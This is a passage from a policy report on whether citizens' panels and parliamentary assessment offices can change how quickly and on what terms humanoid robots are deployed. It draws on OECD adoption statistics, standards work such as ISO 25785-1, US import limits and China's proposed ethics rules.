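It also helps if the authority that hears the demand can carry it out. San Francisco controls its pavements, the Danish parliament controlled the biotechnology money, and South Korea's government could stop work by a state-controlled company. The European Parliament had to ask the Commission for a law, Robotics4EU could only forward comments to robot makers, and San Francisco had no power to restrict robotaxis. This explanation fits every effect on pace in the table, but it does not predict whether an authority will use its power. The French state ran the 5G auction and could have postponed it, but did not.

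Organised allies were active in many of the cases where conditions changed. Environmentalists had lobbied the Danish committee, unions and campaigners had sought notice of layoffs for years, and disability organisations wanted access to driverless services. Joss, who surveyed Danish members of parliament, also thought participation worked better alongside a strong civil society. The French convention is again the exception. Protests preceded it and its British counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American research institute, and left-wing deputies later argued for the moratorium, but 5G went ahead. In Taiwan, a minister backed the assembly, which probably helped more than a protest movement would have.

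Most of the conditions that governments adopted cost investors little, including Denmark's exclusion of animal experiments, the American notice law and Britain's rules on liability for driverless cars. Hyundai's union asked for a veto over robots, which could have cost the company far more, and did not get it. But the French government refused a fairly cheap moratorium, while the costlier Korean pause went ahead.

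These explanations often apply to the same cases, and there are too few cases to separate them. Power to act looks necessary. Beyond that, what the decision-maker already wanted seems to matter more than the promise, the timing or the cost. Moon needed a way out of an election pledge, Macron wanted 5G, and Taiwan's digital minister wanted an anti-fraud law.

### How often authorities adopt proposals

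The figures from larger collections look more encouraging. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covers 289 panels, nearly all of them in the organisation's mostly rich member countries. Public authorities commissioned the panels between 1986 and 2019 and recruited their members by random selection. Technology was among the most common subjects at national level. In 76 per cent of the cases with data on implementation, the authority carried out more than half of the recommendations. In 36 per cent it carried out all of them, and in 11 per cent it carried out none.

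But the OECD had these data for only 55 of the 289 panels. If every authority with missing data had ignored its panel, the share that carried out more than half of the recommendations would fall to about 15 per cent, and if they had all complied, it would exceed 95 per cent. Authorities probably followed these 55 panels more than average, because much of the information came from people who organise or promote such panels. The report also uses "accepted" and "implemented" for the same figures, but the two can be very different, as with Macron's formal acceptance of the 5G moratorium.

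Later updates have added many cases without settling this. By 2023 the collection had grown to 733 cases in 34 countries, according to the OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* reports more than 80,000 participants in OECD member countries. *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?* summarises an update in which authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about four-fifths in 2020. Authorities may have become less willing to accept recommendations, or the OECD may have found more of the cases in which they accepted fewer than half.

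In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) chose their sample more carefully. They studied 39 exercises that local governments in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between 2007 and 2011, selected at random within groups defined by region, town size, experience and type of exercise. They then traced as many as 20 proposals from each, using official documents and 162 interviews. They counted a proposal as rejected if the council accepted it but did nothing.

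Of the 571 proposals with a reliably established outcome, councils carried out 35 per cent in full and about 31 per cent in part, and rejected about 31 per cent. Most exercises had mixed results, with only four councils carrying out every proposal and only three carrying out none. These results are better than cynics would expect, but many of the proposals were small, such as a walking trail from a castle. The exercises included neighbourhood councils and public budgeting as well as one-off consultations, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many of a national robot panel's proposals would be carried out.

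The reasons for success are more likely to carry over. Font and colleagues estimated that a proposal had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation if both the governing party and the responsible civil servants completely supported it, and 17 per cent otherwise. A proposal that challenged existing policy had a 26 per cent chance, compared with 42 per cent for one that did not. Councils were about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one. The size and wealth of the town made no measurable difference.

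The design of the exercise also mattered. Proposals from exercises with facilitators, good information and outside consultants had a 45 per cent chance of full implementation. In participatory budgeting, where residents help to decide how to spend part of a council's budget, the chance was 51 per cent, against 30 per cent for other exercises. The council has usually set that money aside before residents meet. Similarly, more of a robot panel's proposals would be implemented if the authority had reserved a budget or had yet to decide on a permit.

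The French climate convention looks less like a complete failure when researchers count all its proposals. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, a London School of Economics analysis, finds that the government implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations, about twice the share an environmental news site had calculated in 2021, and another 51 per cent in modified form. It also finds that the government preferred incentives to regulation. If a government had the same preference on robots, a panel would be more likely to get a grant scheme than binding rules.

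### Would it have happened anyway?

An authority can adopt a proposal that it was already planning to carry out. Font and colleagues think that many of the successful Spanish proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. A high success rate can therefore mislead. On their estimates, a panel that asked only for things officials already supported might have 46 per cent of its proposals carried out instead of 17 per cent, but it would have changed less. Adopted proposals that lacked full support are better evidence of influence.

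*Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) reviews 131 publications on how citizens' panels affect policy. It distinguishes three outcomes: a decision matches a recommendation, politicians or the media take the recommendation into account, or an authority lastingly changes how it makes policy. A decision can match a recommendation without being influenced by it. After a Canadian deliberative poll on energy, policy reflected the participants' views, but a closer study found that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the policy.

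The review cannot give a success rate, because it counts publications rather than results. But Jacquet and van der Does suggest using process tracing to investigate individual cases. The researcher lists the steps by which a panel could have affected a decision and looks for evidence of each one. For the Danish exclusion of 1987, a researcher would need to find out whether committee members had the panel's document before they signed their report, and whether any changed position after reading it.

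Without such evidence, it is easy to give a panel too much credit. A jury of 47 South Australian citizens met in 2014 to advise the state on road safety. The OECD presents the jury as an example of effectiveness because, after the state adopted its advice, fatal and serious injuries fell 28 per cent from their 2012 peak. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year, so a comparison that starts from the peak would probably show an improvement even if the jury had never met.

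Famous cases are also unrepresentative. The Korean panel became well known because a president followed its recommendation, and the French convention partly because a president rejected some of its proposals. An Austrian consensus conference that Jacquet and van der Does describe led to no parliamentary debate or bill, and nobody referred to it after the closing ceremony, so few people outside Austria would choose it as an example. The table above has the same bias because it includes only cases with a reasonable written record. The proportion of successes in it is therefore a poor guide to the next panel's chances.

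One improvement is to compare each recommendation with existing policy. This is a harder test than the OECD's because an authority gets no credit for accepting what it was already doing, and it is closer to what people usually mean by influence. The dataset *Data and Supplements to "Citizens' assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate* (2026) covers 488 recommendations from five national climate assemblies and one at state level. The study that uses it, part of a dissertation by Pfeffer (2026), concludes in its title that assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy, "but it's been rare".

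Governments could make it easier to tell whether a panel influenced their decisions. In 2014 Melbourne's council asked 43 randomly selected residents for advice on its ten-year financial plan. It printed their recommendations verbatim in the final document, with its decision on each. Readers could see what the council had accepted, but not what it had intended to do before the panel met. If a ministry published its draft plans first, anyone could check what changed.

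### Effects on debate and knowledge

Defenders of panels and assessment offices argue that adoption is too narrow a test. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, distinguish two justifications for participatory assessment. The first is that it leads to better decisions, and the second is that it is worth doing for its own sake because it makes decision-making more democratic. On the second view, a panel can be worthwhile even if politicians ignore it. Other defenders point to indirect effects, such as a better-informed public or a ministry that learns to consult people.

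People Powered, a group that supports public participation, drew on 66 studies from 24 countries for its summary, *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*. It reports that people who merely learn about an assembly trust government and their fellow citizens more and become more willing to engage in politics. At least three studies support each finding, but we can't tell from that minimum how many studies found no such effect.

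Academic reviewers are more cautious. *Small-scale deliberation and mass democracy*, by van der Does and Jacquet, reviewed 60 studies of long-term effects on participants and of effects on everyone else, and found tentative evidence for most of these effects. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020), a broader review of 212 publications, helps explain why. Most researchers had studied participants' opinions and knowledge, which they can measure with a questionnaire on the last day. Few had studied politicians or citizens who did not take part.

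Some cases had wider effects. The OECD reports that 66 per cent of voters in an exit poll at Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion had heard of the citizens' assembly that had earlier considered the subject. Citizens' juries in Canada on transplants from animals to humans had no clear immediate effect on policy, but researchers who interviewed officials and others a decade later found that the health authorities had developed new procedures for consulting the public, a change that a study of transplant policy alone would have missed.

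Critics can reply that the argument makes failure impossible to show, because a panel counts as a success if politicians adopt its proposals, and also if they ignore them but somebody has learned something. The American office's defenders could likewise call any report a success if a member of Congress had read it.

The criticism is fair when people turn to indirect effects only after a panel has failed to change policy. It is weaker if the organisers say beforehand what effect they expect, in whom and by when. The Irish exit poll could have shown that hardly anybody had heard of the assembly. Robotics4EU, by contrast, reported how opinions changed among its own participants, which is little evidence of how anyone else's opinions changed. Organisers who rely on indirect effects should also compare the panel with cheaper ways to achieve them, such as a television programme or a school visit.

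The argument that participation is good in itself does not depend on any of these measurements. It is a reasonable argument about democracy, but it gives hospital patients or warehouse workers no reason to expect a panel to change how robots are used.

### Abolition and neglect

Most panels disband after they report, so a government that dislikes a panel's conclusions rarely has to abolish it. The Danish parliament's environment group never discussed the 2003 statement. An assessment office can raise the subject again, but it needs money every year. The US Congress and the Danish parliament both cut off that money, and few voters would notice either loss. Lucivero and colleagues see such cuts as a sign that assessment offices risk becoming irrelevant, and add that an office too close to the establishment may be accused of obstructing democracy.

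A legal duty to assess technology does more to keep assessments going than to get their results used. South Korea has assessed a technology every year since 2011, whether or not officials used the results. Panels that depend on one politician are even less secure. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* links South Australia's citizens' juries closely to one premier, Jay Weatherill, although some of their recommendations became law.

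More authorities are making panels permanent. The OECD counted 41 such arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, most of them local or regional. A permanent panel can check what happened to its advice, but a temporary one can also do this if the authority calls it back. For example, Dakota County in Minnesota asked 24 citizens about its land-use plan in 1997 and later reconvened them to vote on whether the final plan reflected their recommendations.

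A rule is harder to neglect than a report. San Francisco's robot ordinance will apply until the council votes to change it.

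## Which decisions about robots a panel or assessment office could change

At least eight kinds of decision affect how general-purpose robots come into use, and different people make each of them. A panel that wants fewer robots on a shopping street has to persuade a city council, while a panel that wants robots to keep further away from people may have more success with a standards committee.

| Decision | Who decides | Pace or conditions | Where a panel could enter |
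|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety law | Legislators and safety regulators | Conditions | Before a bill, or while regulators write detailed rules |
| Technical standards | Committees of manufacturers and technical experts | Conditions | Comments on drafts through a national standards body |
| Public-space permits | City councils or state agencies | Both | Before the first permits and at each renewal |
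| Purchasing by hospitals and care services | Hospital boards and care managers | Both | Before the buyer invites bids |
| Workplace agreements | Employers with unions or works councils | Mainly conditions | Only if both sides invite it |
| Liability and insurance | Legislators, courts and insurers | Conditions, with some effect on pace | When legislators revise liability law |
| Subsidies | Ministries and research funders | Mainly pace | When a ministry sets the terms of its grants |
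| Trade limits | National governments | Pace | Almost nowhere |

Purchasing is probably the easiest of these decisions for a panel to change. A hospital board could ask 15 patients, nurses and porters whether it should buy humanoid porters. The board could write any conditions they agreed on into the contract within weeks, without waiting for a new law. The contract might let any nurse stop a robot, in line with the warning in Stanford University's review that humanoids must not take away people's ability to override them. It might also let the hospital return the robots after six months. The decision would bind only one hospital, but others could copy the contract.

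A panel could also influence the conditions attached to subsidies. A ministry that pays firms to adopt robots can require them to publicly report injuries and near misses. A firm that dislikes the terms can still buy robots with its own money, so the panel would influence only subsidised purchases.

Panels have less to offer on insurance. They can tell legislators who they think should pay when a robot hurts someone, but insurers base their premiums on expected claims. Product safety law is more promising, although a national panel in the European Union would have to take account of rules that apply to all member states. Such a panel would have more influence over where people use robots than over how makers build them.

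### Standards for robots that balance

Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who cut it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which the committee's members review before a wider vote.

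Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a technology company taking part. If the committee keeps to that timetable, the standard will appear in mid-2028. The EU's new machinery rules apply from January 2027, so makers will probably have to comply with them for about 18 months before the standard exists.

Novanta describes the working group as manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts who spend several days at a time debating the wording. According to Werner in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, between 40 and 50 experts were due at one meeting in Barcelona. Neither account mentions patients, trade unions or consumer groups. These groups can usually apply to join through a national standards body, but a patients' association, unlike a manufacturer, can't treat the travel and staff time as a cost of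 developing a product.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It therefore leaves out shops, amusement parks and stations, where most of the recent growth in humanoid robots has taken place, as well as homes. A hospital corridor full of visitors would presumably fall outside it too.

For robots outside industrial settings, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on personal care robots. That standard is 12 years old, and ISO is revising it. The proposed revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks in different situations, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in the article that these omissions are a serious gap, and also objects that the revision has no means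 of enforcement. The second objection is better addressed to legislators, because a standard becomes compulsory only when a law or contract requires it.

Others have found similar gaps. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's slides on the work of the standards organisation ASTM, lists balance, emotional influence and contact with untrained users among the risks that existing standards do not cover. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Engineers therefore have less research to draw on when writing a rule about emotional influence than when writing one about collisions.

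Lay people could contribute most to standards for robots' behaviour. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey for a working group on how humanoids should use distance, touch, eye movement, gesture and tone of voice around people. The group wants input from people with expertise in subjects such as human interaction and humanoid robots. A woman who has had strangers wash and dress her for ten years knows a good deal about unwelcome touch but might not think of herself as an expert. A panel could collect such knowledge and send it to the group in a usable form.

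The best time to influence ISO 25785-1 is probably the next stage. After a committee draft, ISO normally circulates an enquiry draft, and national standards bodies vote on it and often invite public comment. European committees began work on adopting the same standard in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A panel that reported after the final vote would have to wait for the next revision, which can take a long time, as with the care robot standard.

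### American limits on foreign robots

The United States has recently restricted the supply of general-purpose robots more than any panel has, and it did so for national security reasons. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. According to the FCC (2026), attackers could spy on Americans through networked robots or take control of the machines, and dependence on foreign suppliers is itself a risk.

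Most electronic devices need the commission's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and devices on the list cannot get it. The definition covers autonomous mobile robots and four-legged machines as well as humanoids, according to the law firm Fenwick. It applies to robots made in any foreign country, including allies, unless the Department of War approves them.

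This restriction applies only to new models, according to an FCC fact sheet, although news reports called it an import ban. Shops can still import and sell models that the commission has already authorised, owners can keep using them, and federal agencies can still buy foreign robots. The effect on the number of robots in use should therefore be small at first and grow as the authorised models go out of date.

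A panel would have found it very hard to take part. A group of security agencies convened by the White House sent its findings on 27 July, and the commission acted the next day. By law, the commission must follow such findings and cannot add equipment on its own initiative.

Congress was already considering a similar measure. In June, three representatives from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would put certain humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries on the same list (Ripon Advance, *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, 2026). At a hearing in July, lawmakers argued for acting before Chinese robots became widespread in American industry (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security*, 2026). Their reasoning resembles Collingridge's, though they were worried about espionage and sabotage. The House also passed a bill to stop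 the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026).

Further limits may follow. On 28 October President Trump ordered trade talks after an investigation found that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that the order imposes no tariffs for now. Officials must update the president within 180 days, by late April 2027, and he may then choose tariffs, fees or quotas. A quota would directly limit the number of robots. An assembly could in principle report in that time, but the order calls for negotiations with other governments, and nobody has proposed asking citizens.

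None of these measures deals with what a robot may do in somebody's home, where an American-made humanoid could fall on a child just as a foreign one could.

### China's targets and proposed rules

The Chinese government is trying both to speed up deployment and to set conditions on it. The ruling party's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes advances in humanoid robots, and robot companies receive massive state support, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies began an initiative to put humanoids into regular use in typical workplaces by the end of the year. They also want the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units.

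In August the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standards would cover ethics, unique identifiers, the grading of robots' abilities and assessments of social impact. These assessments could give technology assessors a regular role, depending on who carries them out and whether a bad result can stop a product.

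On 2 December the ministry went further and proposed a compulsory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, along with eight others on subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety. According to Xinhua, the ethics standard would require a humanoid to:

- remind people, for as long as it is switched on, that it is a robot;
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact;
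- have a single control that turns off its emotional mode;
- avoid encouraging emotional dependence;
- protect private situations automatically and delete personal data after a set time;
- carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

South Korea's 2020 assessment of social robots also warned of dependence and data leaks, but it led to no such rule. The Chinese proposal is much more specific, and it comes while few humanoids work in homes, so makers can still change their designs cheaply. However, "encouraging emotional dependence" will be hard to define, because a robot that greets an old man by name each morning may encourage it whether or not its maker intended that.

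The public had 30 days to comment on the August plan but has only seven, from 3 to 9 December, to comment on the proposed compulsory standards, which is too little time to recruit and brief a panel. The December proposals are for projects to write standards, so the detailed wording will come later, and the ministry will presumably ask for comments on that too. But the ministry also promotes the robots, and inviting written comments gives it no reason to hear from people who would prefer not to have them.

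### One machine in many settings

Regulators have usually been able to tell where a machine will work. Hospital beds go to hospitals and forklifts to warehouses, and each place has its own rules and inspectors. It is harder to predict where a general-purpose robot will work. Counterpoint Research reports that the Chinese company AgiBot sells versions of its X2 humanoid for shows, guiding visitors, research and producing training data. Many go to China's rental market, so the same robot might dance at a shopping centre one day and be used in a school soon after.

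Different rules could apply to a supermarket's humanoid robot as it moves from place to place. The draft ISO standard would cover it in a closed stockroom but not on the shop floor among customers. If it then carried shopping to a customer's home, the city's pavement rules would apply on the way, and perhaps the care robot standard inside.

Even if every authority along this route does its job properly, some uses of the robot may go unchecked. The city might assume that the safety regulator had checked the robot for use near children, when the regulator had checked it only for use near trained workers. A parliament's assessment office is better placed to find such omissions than a panel convened by one hospital or city, because it can examine how the robot is used across different settings.

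Software updates add a second difficulty. A robot that can only fetch and carry when it is sold may be able to cook or lift a person out of bed a year later. The draft ISO standard excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. An update that let such a robot walk by itself would bring it within the standard's scope after the sale, even with no change to its motors or frame.

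Under the American limits, robots that are already authorised may also receive updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. The permission covers updates that reduce harm to consumers, such as security repairs, but does not clearly cover new skills.

A panel that approves a particular model is approving something that an update may soon change. It would do better to decide which tasks a robot may do and where. For example, it could accept humanoids that carry laundry in a care home but ask for a new review before any of them lifts a resident. That rule would apply to new products and to robots that gain the ability to lift through an update.

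### A timetable for an assembly on household humanoids

Suppose a government asks 100 citizens on what conditions, if any, it should allow companies to sell humanoid robots for use in homes. The table gives a slow and a fast timetable for the whole process, with illustrative durations.

| Step | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: agree the question, budget and mandate | 2 months | 2 weeks |
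| Recruitment and briefing material | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Sessions | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| Report | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Government's reply | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Rule | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Total | 22 months | 22 weeks, or about 5 months |

Both timetables are realistic in the right circumstances. France took about as long as the slow timetable to get from the first meeting of its climate convention to the climate law. South Korea's reactor poll was quicker than the fast timetable, but it did not have to produce a new rule. Six weeks is enough to make a safety rule only if ministers already have the legal power and officials draft the options while the citizens are still meeting.

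If annual sales multiply by g each year in the meantime, they will be g^(m/12) times as high after m months. Sales that double each year, for example, will be about 3.6 times as high after 22 months (2^(22/12)) and about 1.3 times as high after five (2^(5/12)).

Worldwide humanoid shipments rose from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode, a 3.7-fold increase. This is much faster than forecast. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected Chinese output to grow by 94 per cent in 2026, and doubling was a reasonable forecast early in the year. Counterpoint Research's forecast for the whole of 2026 implies 3.1-fold growth. IDC forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030, about ten times Counterpoint's forecast for 2026, which implies growth of about 1.8 times a year.

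| Assumption | Growth in a year | After 22 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term forecasts to 2030 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Sales double each year | 2 times | 3.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Counterpoint Research's forecast for 2026 | 3.1 times | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| TechNode's figures, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.7 times | 11 times | 1.7 times |

At the measured rate, annual sales would be about four times as high when a slow assembly reported, after 13 months, and 11 times as high when the rule was ready, after 22 months. This rate probably will not last that long, because it starts from a very small number of robots, but the market would nearly triple even under the long-term forecasts. The choice of growth rate matters far less under the fast timetable.

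Household robots are a special case because a single country could probably spend 22 months on the slow process and still decide before household humanoids became common. On Counterpoint's figures, household robots make up at most about 3 per cent of shipments, or 1,500 of the 50,000 robots it expects makers to ship in 2026. If sales doubled each year and the share stayed the same, companies would sell about 5,500 household humanoids worldwide during the slow process and about 700 during the fast one. Even at the measured growth rate, which is higher, they would sell only about 12,000 during the slow process. A single country would have a fraction of these.

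That conclusion depends on the share staying low, and one cheap and popular model could raise it within a few months. Robots that serve or guide customers are already more numerous, at about 19 per cent of shipments. On the doubling assumption, companies would sell about 35,000 of them during the slow process, and some shops would have reorganised their staff around them before the rule was ready. For robots in shops, the fast timetable is worth its disadvantages, which include less time to learn and a smaller choice of participants.

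### A single assembly, a standing panel or a triggered review

A single assembly suits a one-time decision, such as whether a hospital should sign a particular contract. It is less suited to setting rules for household humanoids, whose abilities will have changed by the time the rules take effect. The government could call another assembly, but each new one would need its own budget and political decision, and a minister who disliked the first report would have little reason to ask for a second.

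A standing panel keeps its members for a year or two and replaces some of them at regular intervals. This saves the recruitment time, which is about six weeks of the fast timetable, and the members already know how the machines work. A standing panel could also send a useful comment within the seven days that the Chinese ministry allows, which is too little time to recruit a new assembly.

But people who meet robot makers every month may start to think like them, or at least to worry about their problems. Replacing members regularly limits this, though the panel loses some experience. The panel also needs annual funding, and the American and Danish assessment offices both lost theirs.

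A triggered review begins automatically when sales or accidents reach a level the law set in advance. Suppose a country sells 100 household humanoids a year and requires a review when annual sales reach 1,000. If sales double each year, the review starts after about 40 months. At TechNode's measured growth rate, it starts after 21 months. A review scheduled for three years from now would come at about the right time in the first case and more than a year late in the second.

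The trigger depends on a reliable count, which market research does not provide. ChinaTechNews introduced its figures for the first half of 2026 by saying that nobody really knew how many humanoids had been shipped. A legislature would have to require sellers to report their sales, and unique codes like those China has proposed would make the reports easier to check. The legislature would also have to count robots that gain new abilities through software, since sales figures don't show these changes.

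An incident trigger responds to actual harm, so the review starts only after the harm has occurred. California's regulators, for example, acted against Cruise only after a serious accident. A review that starts after the third near miss would come earlier, but it gives companies a reason to classify near misses as something else. Reports from hospitals, which don't sell robots, would be harder to suppress.

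For household humanoids, the best arrangement is probably a small standing panel that is legally required to review the rules when sales or incidents reach a set level. This trigger prevents a minister from ignoring a growing market, and the panel can start work without months of preparation. Permits for a single street or a contract for one hospital do not need a standing panel or a trigger.

### Would other countries get ahead?

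Critics object that a country that stops to consult its citizens will lose the robot industry to one that doesn't. American politicians have openly expressed this fear. Representative John Moolenaar, who introduced the GUARD Act, accused Chinese companies of flooding the market with subsidised machines, which he said could bankrupt American makers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told executives in June that an arms race in robotics was coming, according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026).

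The objection is stronger for robots than for many other products, because makers need recordings of robots at work to train new ones. A country that keeps robots out for two years loses sales, and its companies may also fall behind in data and could find it hard to catch up.

Supporters of panels can reply that the two leading countries, the United States and China, already put other aims ahead of rapid deployment when they care enough. The American limits keep out new foreign models, many of them cheaper than American ones, so some buyers will get robots later or pay more. The limits may even inconvenience American developers such as the chip company Nvidia, which had based a reference design for humanoids on a body made by the Chinese company Unitree, according to Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). China is proposing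 compulsory limits on how humanoids behave towards their users.

The Chinese example is better evidence for placing conditions on deployment than for delaying it, since the government is also pushing deployment forward. The American example shows that a government will accept slower deployment for the sake of security, but not that one would accept it for the sake of nursing homes.

The effect on competition also depends on what a panel recommends. A rule that every household humanoid must have an obvious stop button applies to both imported and domestic robots, so it gives foreign makers no advantage in that country. A pause on all sales would hurt a domestic maker more, since the maker probably depends more on its home market. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, expects that even losing access to the United States will not materially slow Chinese development. If so, a six-month pause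 in one city or small country would harm makers very little, though it also would not slow deployment elsewhere.

The fear of falling behind is a good argument against a long national pause on every kind of robot, but a weak one against asking citizens what conditions robots should meet in homes, in hospitals and on pavements.

### People waiting for care

A delay may also harm people who need help. Stanford University's review projects that a fifth of Americans will be over 65 by 2030 and describes a serious shortage of qualified carers. Humanoid robots could help with lifting, walking and delivering medicine. If deliberation takes a year, a man who stays in bed until noon because nobody is free to lift him could spend another year without that help.

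He loses little from the delay at present, because no humanoid on sale can safely do the job in an ordinary home. The same review places elder care and home service among the uses that demand the most dexterity and safety. He will lose more from a delay once the robots work, so a government should hold the deliberation now. In the meantime, it can allow supervised trials with volunteers, which would help some people early and give the panel better evidence than a video.

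People who need care should be on the panel. They could benefit most from the robots, and would be harmed most if a care service used the robots as a reason to send fewer human carers. A random sample of 100 might include only a few people who need care, so the organisers would have to deliberately recruit more.

### Expertise and sponsors

Another objection is that robots are too technical for lay people, which is true of much of the work. A panel of citizens cannot calculate how quickly a humanoid must shift its weight after a push, and trying would waste time.

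Engineers can estimate how often a robot will fall and how hard it will land, but whether that risk is acceptable in a room where a baby is crawling is not a technical question. The committee writing the standard for robot balance has no special authority on it. A panel of citizens can answer it if the engineers clearly explain their estimates and the uncertainty in them. Since a panel has no laboratory of its own, an assessment office could prepare the figures and check the companies' claims.

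Sponsors are a more serious problem, because whoever pays for a panel can influence its question, its witnesses and what happens to its report. Robotics4EU reported the conditions citizens set, but it was funded to encourage the use of robots. A robot maker that funded a panel on household humanoids would be even less likely to ask whether people wanted them.

A publicly funded panel can still have a conflict of interest when the ministry that pays for it also promotes robots, as in China and South Korea. A parliament could fund the panel through its own assessment office, perhaps with a small charge on each robot sold. The money from the charge would have to go to parliament without conditions, and the panel's budget should not rise with sales, or the panel would have a reason to want more robots. Parliament could also let opponents and makers of robots write separate chapters of the panel's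 briefing, as the Korean reactor committee did.
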